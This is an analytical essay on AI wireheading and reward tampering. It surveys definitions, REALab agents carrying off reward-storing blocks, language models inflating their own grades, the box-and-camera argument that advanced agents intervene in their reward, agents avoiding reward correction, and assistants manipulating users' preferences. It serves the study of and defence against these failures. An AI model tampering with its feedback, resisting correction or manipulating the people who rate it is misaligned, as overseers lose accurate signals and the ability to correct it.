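A better measure of narrowness might be how much of what people care about stays the same when the reading changes. Small domes raise every reading without changing the weather, and rewritten tests pass while the function still fails. This measure works for both examples, but the goal then determines both what the channel is for and which unchanged facts matter when deciding that the channel is narrow.

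Armstrong's next two cases show how much judgement is involved. A school that teaches to the test aims at the results and neglects the education they are supposed to reflect. He says this usually isn't wireheading, because teachers would drill students and have them memorise facts anyway. This reason has little to do with size, since a two-hour exam is a very narrow measure of years of schooling. Teaching to the test seems to differ from wireheading because it raises the marks by changing what the students know, whereas altering the answer sheets would raise them without changing the students.

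Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, turn a similar idea into a formal criterion. An action is "task-focused" if it affects the agent's observations only by changing the state of the world:

O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

Here O is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. Given s′, a task-focused action has no further effect on what the agent observes. An agent wireheads if it picks an action that is not task-focused in order to exploit the observation.

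Teaching to the test passes this criterion if the state includes what the students know. The small domes also pass if the state includes the air around the barometers, because the AI changes that air and the barometers measure it correctly. Under the criterion, the domes then count as ordinary work, although Armstrong calls them clear wireheading. To reach his conclusion, one would have to treat that air as part of the instrument instead of the state. Africa and Ting's formula is exact, but its result depends on what someone chooses to include in the state.

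The other case is an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and scored more by going in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly than it could by finishing the course. *Defining AI wireheading* classes this as a proxy failure but probably not as wireheading, because the game is small and the agent was supposed to drive around and hit targets. Armstrong would find it more natural to call it wireheading if an agent earned its score by going in circles in a corner of SimCity, where the score reflects building and running a whole city.

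So the same behaviour can change category when the environment gets bigger. If the makers of CoastRunners added fishing and boat repair, the boat's circling would count as closer to wireheading, even though the boat was behaving the same way. That change of category makes sense only if the score is now supposed to reflect fishing and repair as well, which again depends on the makers' goal.

The words "instead of moving towards the goal" raise a separate difficulty, because an agent can tamper and still do its task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave an agent in a small simulated world the task of finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. The agent also had three simulated needs and earned extra reward for relieving them. One action did nothing except reset the needs. Metoyer calculated that the best strategy uses this action once or twice in each episode and then finishes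 the task.

Metoyer calls pressing the button reward tampering, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input. By Armstrong's definition, an agent that presses the button once and then reaches the goal hasn't obviously wireheaded. The definitions differ here because Everitt and colleagues ask what the agent did to the reward system, while Armstrong also asks whether the agent neglected the goal.

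### Whether the category has a remedy of its own

Everitt replied to the second post that he had moved away from the word "wireheading". He preferred to divide reward hacking into gaming and tampering, and then to name the part the agent tampered with, such as the reward function, the observations or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. In these terms, he translated Armstrong's definition as tampering with goal measurement. Naming the part helps in practice because engineers protect a wire differently from a person.

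*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a later post, sorts cases in a similar way and reserves "wireheading" for direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. This works well for the counter and the wire but less well for the small domes, where the AI hasn't touched any part of the apparatus and one has to count the air as part of the reward function's input.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted in a comment that wireheading is a very useful category. He sees it as a fuzzy part of specification gaming, his term for reward hacking in general. He would be surprised if a solution handled all wireheading but left the rest of specification gaming unsolved, because no particular feature seems to set wireheading apart. He accepted that particular kinds with clear features, such as reward tampering, can have their own solutions, but he doesn't expect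 those kinds to be the major sources of risk from AI.

Africa and Ting take nearly the opposite view. They write that the solutions "differ fundamentally", since a better reward function doesn't stop an agent that controls its own reward signal. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the model's own grade was its reward, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. A version rewarded by an outside measure reached an accuracy of about 0.20. In a third version, where the model's grade had no effect on its reward, its grades for summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

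Cutting the link between grade and reward therefore removed much of the inflation without changing the measure of a good summary. The same remedy would not help with a summary that scores well and reads badly, which supports the claim that different failures need different remedies. The result doesn't refute Shah, who had already made an exception for kinds of tampering with clear features, and a grade that the model writes itself clearly fits that exception. The experiment was also small, with two models and three tasks.

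Agents learned the door task in 2 of 80 training runs with Metoyer's button and in 71 of 80 without it. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, they learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20. This remedy is simple because the tampering is a single action that a programmer can penalize. To penalize the domes in the same way, a programmer would first have to decide which building projects count as tampering.

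Metoyer's results also bear on a suggestion from another commenter on Armstrong's second post, who thought all these failures could be fixed by using a reward that matches the real goal, or many rewards with declining weight, so that abusing any one of them stops being worthwhile. In Metoyer's setup, an agent could get at most 0.75 per episode from the reward for relieving needs. Finishing the task gave more than that in every layout he checked, yet the agents with the button mostly failed to learn the task. Limiting the reward from tampering didn't ensure that an ordinary learning algorithm would learn the task, at least in this small setting.

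The comments on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* contain a more direct challenge to Shah. One reader claimed that an agent which judges its plans by its present values would reject every kind of tampering, because breaking a camera doesn't pick up any rubbish. If so, this design would solve tampering but not gaming. Another reader replied that the agent's present values could favour the tampering itself.

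### How much of the goal a test needs

At the end of his first post, Armstrong suspects that wireheading-style failures in several areas of AI safety depend on what people value, and that any test for them therefore needs at least a partial statement of those values. These areas include low impact and corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had sought a general definition of low impact that would keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal was dangerous.

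Armstrong later illustrated the difficulty with an AI that has only four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light, and its makers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Anyone would call the war high-impact and the yellow light harmless, but one can write down a set of values on which a yellow light is the worst thing imaginable and a war is minor. A formula that treats all possible values equally can't distinguish the two outcomes, so someone has to rule out the absurd values.

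This requires much less than a complete account of what people want. Armstrong notes that people who disagree about morality and politics would agree that a low-impact robot shouldn't smash vases and can ignore air currents. Similarly, to test for tampering with the barometers, we need to know that they are there to represent the atmosphere, but not what weather anyone prefers.

The strictest form of the claim is hard to refute, because the software and its behaviour are the same with the tester and with the inspector. The more interesting version is that stating the necessary values is a large part of the work. One critic of Armstrong's argument replied that engineers often solve problems that are impossible to solve in full generality, and that a capable AI might form sensible concepts without anyone defining them formally.

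A general tampering detector could test this version of the view. It would have to classify behaviour in many new tasks without a specially written description of the goal. Some tasks would come in pairs, with the same behaviour wanted in one and unwanted in the other. If the detector were reliable using only the ordinary context, designers would have little left to specify. Armstrong could answer that it had learned the relevant values from human writing. That answer would defend the claim that values are needed, but not the claim that they are hard to state.

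Current benchmarks mostly get the values from their designers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), for example, applies the previous section's method of planting and listing hacks to tasks in a computer terminal. Without such a list, instructions leave gaps. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* notes that a task described in ordinary language doesn't list everything an agent may or may not do, which creates a grey area when the agent has access to many files and tools.

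*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming tasks, includes two borderline cases. If a problem is ambiguous and the tests reject some correct answers, an agent that edits the tests to accept them may be helping its user. An agent that deletes the tests after passing them hasn't changed its result, but most users wouldn't want the tests deleted. By Armstrong's definition, the second agent hasn't wireheaded, because the tests had already measured its work. A rule against touching test files would prohibit both actions.

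*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counted an exploit only if the agent carried it out and the commands themselves showed its purpose. Language models read every run, and auditors checked each counted case by hand. The auditors published eleven borderline cases with the rest of the audit but did not count them. In one kind of borderline case, an agent had edited a copy of the checking program and used it for measurements during development. Editing the checker that produces the final score would have counted as an exploit.

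## The view that every reward system is part of the world the agent acts on

The barometers, the wire and the counter in Armstrong's weather example are physical objects, and so are the people who decide what to send along the wire. Any feedback has to reach an agent through physical things in the same world as the agent's task. On this view, no part of the reward system lies outside the environment, and drawing it outside in a diagram doesn't prevent the agent from affecting it.

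### Agents without a clean boundary

Demski and Garrabrant make the general point in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They begin with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. At each step, AIXI takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses actions with high expected reward. Nothing else passes between AIXI and the environment, so the environment can't change how AIXI computes.

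Demski and Garrabrant call an agent embedded if it is made of the same material as the world around it, and the world can change it as it changes the world. A person acting in the real world is embedded, unlike someone playing a video game, who is largely separate from the game's world. A robot is also embedded, because its processor warms the room and its arm could pull out its own memory.

Everitt and colleagues class reward tampering as a problem of embedded agency because people often consider the reward process part of the agent. Sutton and Barto's convention puts the reward process outside the agent, but an embedded agent may be able to act on it under either description.

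One objection is that an agent can't necessarily affect everything in its world. The cleaning robot can't affect the rain, and a reward computer in a locked building might be just as safe from tampering.

A useful reward has to depend on what the agent does. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an agent meant to put an apricot on a plate. A human observer presses a button on seeing an apricot there, and the button sends the reward. This works as long as the button press coincides with a real apricot on the plate. But the reward carries information about the task only if the agent can affect the button through what it puts on the plate, and a wax apricot could also lead the observer to press it.

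### A reward stored in two blocks

Kumar and colleagues built the REALab simulator without a protected reward channel, so all feedback has to pass through objects that the agent can push, carry or throw.

The mathematical model behind REALab is a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. It adds a corruption function c to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step t, the agent takes an action and can also send a query Kₜ to whoever or whatever supplies its feedback. Two things then happen:

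Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ)

D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁)

The feedback function δ produces the true feedback D, but the agent receives only D̃, which may be corrupt. The corruption depends on the new state Sₜ₊₁, which the agent's action helps determine, so the agent can influence the corruption.

If the personal assistant program gets its user hooked on games, the user might rate its work at 0.9 when they would have rated it at 0.3 before the program influenced them. D is then 0.3 and D̃ is 0.9. The difference comes from the user's altered state of mind, which is part of Sₜ₊₁.

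Kumar and colleagues separate two purposes that a single reward usually serves. An "environment designer" sets the task and writes the true reward function, which is used only to evaluate the agent. An "agent designer" chooses the feedback from which the agent learns. This feedback can be the true reward, a demonstration, or advice about which actions are good. The agent can corrupt the feedback but cannot see or influence the true reward.

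So even REALab has one score outside the simulated world. The experimenters need it to tell whether an agent has done its task, and they can have it because they wrote the simulation. For the personal assistant, the corresponding score is the user's satisfaction according to their idealized preferences before any manipulation, which nobody can look up. Under the embedded view, the signal an agent learns from can't be outside the world, but people can still judge the agent by some other standard.

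REALab stores feedback in what Kumar and colleagues call registers. The main kind is a pair of blocks, a base block and an offset block, and the stored number is the distance between them along one axis. The program writes a number by moving the offset block to that distance from the base block's original position. It reads the number by measuring how far the offset block is from the base block's current position.

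Suppose the base block starts at position 2 and the program writes a reward of 1, which puts the offset block at position 3. If the agent pushes the offset block to position 8, the register reads 6. The next write moves the block back, so the corruption is temporary. If the agent instead drags the base block to position −3, the register also reads 6, but the next write puts the offset block at 3 again, so the register still reads 6. Every later reward will be too high by 5 unless something moves the base block again.

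### What three agents did with the blocks

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested three agents on a simple REALab task, and Kumar and colleagues describe the results. The task takes place in a large room with small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple in another room is worth 10 points and ends the episode, but the agent has to stand on a sensor to unlock the door.

One agent was a standard reinforcement learner. A program kept the agent's score and wrote each change to a register, which the agent read as its reward. The agent went straight to the register blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. An agent that maximises observed reward would be expected to do this because, in the example above, moving the base block adds 5 to the reward at every later step, while picking up a small apple adds 1 only once.

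Another agent learned by imitation. A trained neural network, standing in for a human demonstrator, wrote the action it would take in the agent's place to the register, and the agent learned to copy it. This agent gathered apples somewhat less well than the demonstrator and left the registers alone. In theory, it could have fixed the register at one value, because a demonstrator that always takes the same action is easy to copy. Kumar and colleagues think it is unclear whether one should expect this learning method to produce such tampering.

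The remaining agent learned from value advice, in which a network rated each possible action and the agent tried to get the highest rating at each step. Far from the registers, it gathered apples as intended. When going after an apple brought it right next to a register, it picked the register up and carried it around, because that immediately raised the rating it read.

All three agents had the same apples and the same kind of movable register, but only two tampered. Whether an agent tampers therefore depends on how it uses its feedback as well as on whether it can reach the feedback. However, these were early experiments on a single simple task, and they don't indicate how often tampering would occur elsewhere. In several REALab experiments, the researchers had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples because agents didn't explore enough to discover that they could tamper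 when the registers were too far away.

One way REALab is easier than the real world is that its agents can finish their tasks without knowing that the registers exist. A personal assistant, by contrast, has to understand its user to be useful, and it can use that understanding to manipulate them. REALab is also only partly embedded, since its agents can't change their own source code. Kumar and colleagues contrast it with Botworld (2014), an earlier platform that inspired many of its features. In Botworld everything, including the agents, is a register, and there is no sharp boundary between the agents and their environment.

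### What the blocks leave unsettled

Kumar and colleagues argue that REALab, which stores feedback in objects, can represent tampering with a reward function as well as with its output, because the two are no different if the observed feedback is identical. For example, an agent could rewrite a program so that each rock earns +1 instead of −1, or it could leave the program alone and add 2 to the output for each rock at every step. It would receive the same numbers either way. REALab's crude blocks can therefore represent a lasting change in a user's preferences as well as a single false report.

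Changing the reward program and altering its output are equivalent in what the agent receives, and so in what it learns from the numbers. The difference still matters to anyone who has to repair the system, because restoring a program is a different job from finding whatever keeps altering its output. It matters even more when a person gives the ratings instead of a program. Someone whose ratings a virus alters on the way to the assistant still has their own preferences, unlike someone the assistant has talked into new ones. The blocks can represent either case, but two-block registers can't reproduce the rocks example, because they can't permanently raise the feedback for particular observations or actions without changing the rest.

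Kumar and colleagues also concede that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that "actively" tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback depends on. They can measure the difference between the number the program wrote to a register and the number that came out. But that difference may be the same whether a robot knocks a block aside on its way to an apple or moves the block to raise its reward.

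A large difference can result from random exploration or from things in the room getting knocked over, so it isn't conclusive evidence that the agent had a reason to tamper. An agent may also do its task well while corrupting feedback that it doesn't need. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing both the corruption and the true reward with those of a baseline agent. The comparison gives evidence about an agent's incentives, but it doesn't establish whether any single movement of a block counts as tampering.

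We could use Everitt and colleagues' definition to classify the movement if the designer had said what the agent must not do to the blocks. In practice, it is hard to list every such condition, because changes that seem unrelated to the feedback can still affect it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that gets its feedback from an on-screen survey. If the assistant magnifies the user's screen, it changes a setting that has almost nothing to do with the survey, but it also changes its feedback if some of the questions become harder to notice. A designer who prohibited altering the survey would probably not have thought of the magnification setting.

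### The box and the camera

Researchers who use REALab know which blocks hold the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent could not learn from the rewards it receives which part of the world holds its own reward.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a thought experiment in which a box displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers want the agent to raise the number on the box by improving the world.

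The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the camera and the box, both explanations fit every reward so far. Cohen and colleagues call this a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal". More training of the same kind wouldn't resolve it, since each new reward would also fit both explanations.

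The argument works only if the agent thinks of both explanations. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does. A person who knew about the camera would soon consider that the reward might depend on what the camera sees.

They also assume that the agent understands the benefits and drawbacks of learning and acts accordingly. Here the agent can test what determines its reward by holding a paper with the number 1 in front of the lens while the box shows 0.4. If the reward is the number on the box, the agent will receive 0.4, and if the reward is the number the camera sees, it will receive 1.

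Whether the agent runs this test depends on two more assumptions: that it has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers prefer, and that it loses little reward by testing, whichever explanation is true. As an invented example, suppose the agent expects 1,000 more steps with an average reward of 0.5, and would lose one full point by running the test. If the camera's view determines the reward, the agent can leave the paper in place afterwards and gain about 0.5 on each of the remaining 999 steps, or roughly 500 points. The test is then worth running if the agent gives that explanation a probability of more than about 0.2%.

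Ring and Orseau's agent could not try its delusion box before deciding whether to use it, so it needed to be about 67% sure at the same average reward. A remote possibility becomes worth pursuing when the agent can test it without giving up much reward.

Since the program reads whatever the camera sees, the agent receives 1 and has a strong incentive to leave the paper up. The designers might try to prevent this by sending a reward of 0 whenever they notice a paper, but the 0 also has to arrive by some physical route. The agent can conclude that its reward is whatever arrives by that route, and look for a way to control the route later. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people.

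Cohen and colleagues also assume that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably intervene in its reward unless some theoretical argument rules this out. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this doesn't hold for simple systems with restricted actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions possible. The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any winnable contest. People who try to take the paper away would be the weaker side. Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

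The ambiguity is hard to deny, because it follows from how the camera, the box and the reward are connected. The conclusion that the agent will intervene depends mainly on the assumption about bias. In the example, designers could prevent the test by making the agent less than 0.2% confident in the camera explanation. For an agent that plans a billion steps ahead, they would need to get its confidence below about two in a billion. It isn't clear that anyone could do this, but a trained system might not start anywhere near 0.2%. An agent that had learned a great deal about what people want might find "improve the world" a much more natural reading of its rewards than "control the camera".

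Critics have mostly disputed the more basic assumption that a trained agent takes its goal from its reward. An agent could know where its reward comes from and still care about something else. Critics have also asked why catastrophe would follow, since an agent could interfere with its reward without harming anyone. The argument holds only if the agent keeps defending its reward against even small risks and wants resources that people need.

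Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including imitation learning and myopia (planning only a short way ahead), but they have concerns about each. In the example, an agent that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to run the test, because it would lose a full point by doing so and gain at most half a point from the result. But REALab's value-advice agent, which also chose each step separately, still picked up a register whenever one was close enough. Myopia discourages an agent from working towards tampering over many steps, but it doesn't prevent tampering that brings immediate reward.

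### Locking the reward away

In practice, designers can respond by keeping the agent away from the reward system. They can encrypt the reward program, run it on a separate machine, or add tripwires that end the episode if anyone disturbs the program. Researchers sometimes call this "boxing" the agent. When Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020, robotics laboratories often did this already by keeping the robot physically apart from the computers that calculated its rewards. Kumar and colleagues accept that careful design may sometimes make feedback fully secure.

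Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to "scale indefinitely" with an agent's capabilities, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. They have no experiment to support this judgement, and it is compatible with isolation working well up to some level of capability. Defenders can also improve, and a well-chosen cipher might withstand a very capable agent.

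But a cipher protects only the part of the reward system it covers. Everitt and colleagues point out that any non-trivial real-world task needs a highly complex mechanism to determine whether the agent has completed it, and that the agent may be able to influence this mechanism inappropriately. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and earns reward for net profit. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, so the profit figure depends on a large amount of software, and the AI finds subtle changes that inflate the figure. The firm could check by selling everything, and might find that assets valued at $1 million fetch $10, but it can't afford to do that often. It also can't move the valuation software out of the AI's reach, because the AI's job includes writing and running such programs.

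Isolating an agent from its reward system is easiest when its task has little to do with the feedback. A robot that stacks crates can work in a different building from the person who scores it, but an assistant whose job is to talk to that person can't be separated from them. Training only on data collected beforehand would remove most opportunities to tamper, but Kumar and colleagues expect realistic projects to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which brings those opportunities back.

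Another option is to detect tampering and penalise it. The designer then has to recognise every form it can take, and even in REALab an agent can push a block indirectly, for example by pushing something else into it. Kumar and colleagues think both isolation and detection are easier in REALab than in reality. If a safeguard fails in REALab, people should be very wary of using it elsewhere, but success in REALab is much weaker evidence that it would work elsewhere.

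In their blog post on reward tampering, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose changing what the agent gains from tampering instead of trying to protect the reward function. Isolating the reward function would still be useful, because it also guards against accidents and against agents that don't work as designed.

An agent could have a reason to falsify a measurement even if its reward were perfectly isolated. Africa and Ting found that language models inflated their own grades much less once those grades no longer affected their reward. They caution that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it could inflate its grades for other purposes, such as influencing whether people deploy it. The grades would still be part of the world, and people would still act on them.

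## Which changes to the environment and to the reward system are wanted

The simplest instruction against tampering is a list of things the agent must leave alone, such as the reward program, the sensors and the people who give ratings. Such a list works only if the changes people want and the changes they don't want affect different objects. A designer could then list any object they were unsure about and let the agent change the rest.

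Osei's cleaning robot is supposed to change what its dirt sensor reports, because a clean square gives a different reading from a dirty one. A list of protected items that included this reading would therefore prohibit cleaning. The designer can protect the sensor instead, so that the robot may vacuum the floor but may not unscrew the sensor above it. But the list would then permit the robot to cover the dirt with a rug, because that doesn't touch the sensor.

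### Turning a camera and repairing a test

A robot that shares its camera with the reward function has to turn the camera to find dirt. Everitt and colleagues allow for this with their intended range of variation, and a list of wanted changes could do the same by letting the robot rotate the camera but not cover it. This still permits too much, because the robot could use the same movement to point the camera at a clean corner whenever a reading is due.

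Repairs are harder to fit into a list, because they change the protected object. If grease gets on the lens, a robot that may not touch the lens can't wipe it. In Everitt and colleagues' grid with the fake diamonds, the tile that adds the fakes can also restore the agent's view, because trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. An agent that steps on the tile once by accident can clear its view by stepping on it four more times. The first three of those steps make the view worse, so an observer who saw only them would reasonably conclude that the agent was tampering.

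Software tests present the same problem. Suppose a test requires a program's answer to equal 0.3 exactly, and it rejects a correct program because computers store such numbers with small rounding errors. An agent could change the test to accept any answer within a billionth of 0.3, which is a standard repair. With a different number on the same line, the test would accept any answer within 1,000 of 0.3, and almost any program would pass.

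A defender of the list could reply that agents should report faulty tests and leave the repairs to people. This is sensible for a company that can spare someone to read the reports. It also lets an agent edit a test once a person has approved the edit, so the rule now depends on a procedure as well as on the object being edited. Someone then has to decide what counts as approval.

### When the agent should not stay away

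In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent tampers by walking around the user to avoid having its reward settings corrected. Everitt and colleagues therefore count preventing updates to the reward function as reward tampering, which connects the subject with corrigibility. An agent that obeyed an instruction to stay away from everything that affects its reward would tamper in this way, because it would also stay away from the user.

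The agent may also have a reason to avoid the correction, even though the user wants it. If the agent judges the future by the reversed settings it starts with, gathering the two rocks is worth 2 points a step. After a correction it would gather only the diamond, which is worth −1 by those same settings, so the correction looks like a loss of 3 points a step.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats the agent's goal as part of the state, so s_G becomes s_G′ when the goal changes from G to G′. This notation covers both corrections and sabotage, as does Everitt and colleagues' rule for updating the reward settings.

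Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. The genuine and forged updates arrive by the same route and overwrite the same program, so a designer cannot keep out the forged one by locking the program without also keeping out the genuine one. The right rule in this case depends on where a change comes from, not on which object it affects: the agent's program should accept only updates from the manufacturer. This is fairly easy to enforce, because engineers can check an update's origin with a digital signature.

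Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent with an incentive to learn more about the user's wishes might forcefully interrogate the user. So the designer wants the agent to approach the user, let the user change the reward, and perhaps ask questions, but not to get answers by any means available.

### Tasks made from the same things as the feedback

In the examples so far, the agent could mostly leave the reward system alone while it worked. Kumar and colleagues describe what happens when it can't. They compare policies that do well on the intended task with policies that tamper. If the two groups are clearly separate, ordinary training on the task may never lead the agent to tamper, even though it could. If they overlap a great deal, accidental tampering may be very hard to avoid.

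The overlap is large when the agent has to handle the things that make up the feedback mechanism to do its task. Kumar and colleagues call this the coupling between the feedback and the task. It is strong for a personal assistant, because every sentence the assistant produces affects the person who rates it.

With strong coupling, an agent is likely to discover tampering by chance during training. Kumar and colleagues point out that an assistant will naturally recommend some political content, and some of it will be polarising. If polarised users give higher or more predictable ratings, training will reinforce those recommendations, even if the assistant did not set out to polarise anyone.

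The size of an agent's actions also affects how easily it can disturb its reward. A robot that chooses one small arm movement at a time may need a long and unlikely sequence of movements to do so, but an agent that instructs a lower-level controller can set off the whole sequence with one choice. Kumar and colleagues note that a single such action, in the middle of otherwise nearly perfect work, could be enough.

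Coupling is weak in REALab, so Kumar and colleagues suggest future tasks that require moving the blocks that store the feedback. A rule against touching the blocks would then prohibit the task.

In their more everyday example, an AI manages an economy, and its reward combines figures such as unemployment, inflation and national output. The AI could lower reported unemployment by influencing how surveyors ask their questions, without anyone finding a job. But governments also revise surveys to make them more accurate, and the AI might have good reason to recommend a revision. Putting the survey on a list of forbidden objects would prevent the fraud but would also preserve the survey's existing errors.

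The list also depends on which feedback the designer chose. Kumar and colleagues describe a supervisor who reads inaccurate news. The news corrupts the agent's feedback if that feedback is the supervisor's approval, because the supervisor approves of things they would reject if they knew better, but not if it is the supervisor's bank balance. An agent that passes on an inaccurate article has therefore interfered with its feedback only in the first case, although most people would object to the article in both.

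### Teaching and manipulation

Some systems are meant to change the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives educational assistants and therapy chatbots as examples. A tutor who leaves a pupil's beliefs and interests exactly as they were has failed. If the pupil also rates the tutor, good teaching changes part of the reward system.

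Manipulation can look like good teaching. Kumar and colleagues suggest that an assistant might persuade its users that the services it can easily automate are the most important ones. It might also persuade them to distrust sources that criticise it. A good teacher also changes what pupils consider important and which sources they trust. The difference is presumably whether the teacher gives true information and good reasons, whether the pupil could reject them, and whose interests the change serves. A rise in the pupil's ratings is not enough to establish any of these things.

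Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people have always considered some shaping of preferences legitimate. Schools try to develop fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran conclude that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Their examples support only the weaker claim that some influence is good. People still argue about which values schools should teach, and schools answer to parents and governments in ways that a company's chatbot may not.

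Even the wording of a question can affect what people say they want. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its results as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities are the same. So when an agent asks its user for a rating, no wording is guaranteed to be neutral.

Designers sometimes deliberately influence the feedback people give. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare examples of behaviour and a program learns a reward function from their choices. The program has to assume a model of how people choose. In one experiment, the researchers reworded the question to make people's choices fit the assumed model better, and the fit improved. One rewording also unintentionally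 moved people's preferences towards a different model.

Here the designers changed the human part of the reward system to get better data from it. If an agent under training had reworded the question in the same way to get choices that suited it, most people would call that tampering. The unintended shift is a further warning, since the researchers tried to make a specific, limited change and still caused an additional one.

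The evidence on how strongly existing software changes people is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which recommendations significantly affected how much users said they enjoyed films and jokes. They also report that most large experiments up to 2020 found fairly mild effects of recommendation algorithms on political polarisation, in both directions. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from 2018 in which people who gave up Facebook before an American election became less polarised and reported greater well-being, but read less news. That study measured the effect of the whole platform rather than the recommendation algorithm alone, so it doesn't contradict the findings Kumar and colleagues cite.

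### Whose preferences count when the agent can change them

Everitt and colleagues can say that a reward function has gone wrong because their model contains fixed intended settings, Θ*, to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues remove that fixed point. In their model, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the person's own standards can change, and the agent's actions can help change them. The transition function becomes

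T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here θ is the person's "cognitive state", which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge an outcome. The person can give the same event a high reward before their cognitive state changes and a low reward afterwards. The designer has to choose which judgement to use when training the agent.

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot respect both her earlier preference and her present one. Carroll and colleagues then add that the assistant may have caused the change. If it learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, it will soothe her. She ends up truly satisfied, but when she gave the first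 instruction she would have been horrified by this outcome.

One response is to freeze the preferences the person has at the start and judge everything by them:

U = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This seems to remove the reason to change the person, because no later opinion affects the score, but it can entrench the preferences people start with. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie likes and optimises for it. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

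Freezing the standard doesn't always keep the person the same either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates his life at −10 for every step. The assistant has changed his preferences, but it keeps encouraging him because it still follows his original ambition.

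Designers could instead judge each step by the preferences the person has at that step:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly do this, since they count each click when the user makes it. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he rates the first step at −100, then becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates every further step at +100. The total is 0 after two steps and grows by 100 with each step after that, so over any longer period the best policy under this objective is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

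A theorem in the same paper generalises the example to cases with two possible reward functions, where the agent can cause a permanent change from one to the other. If the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, the agent has an incentive to make the change when its planning period is long enough. Over time, any one-off loss of reward becomes small compared with the continuing gain. The theorem applies equally to a cured patient and a converted Bob, because its condition concerns only how highly the person rates their life afterwards.

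Judging everything by the person's final preferences is even worse in Bob's case, because his initial objection no longer counts at all. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in total.

| Preferences by which the agent's actions are judged | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Rewards any change that the changed person approves of |
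| Those the person has at the start | Can lock the person in or leave them unhappy |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Those at each step, but the agent must leave their development unaffected | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Those at each step, with planning only one step ahead | Still permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
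| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have, each compared with inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last objective themselves. It accepts a policy π only if every possible version of the person expects to do at least as well under it as under a policy of doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

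The agent then picks an accepted policy for which no other accepted policy would make one version of the person better off without making another worse off. This protects Bob, because the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories would reject the conversion. It may also block help that a person would later value. Suppose a smoker rates a programme for quitting at −5, compared with being left alone, but would rate it at +50 after giving up. The programme is rejected because the smoker, before quitting, slightly prefers to be left alone.

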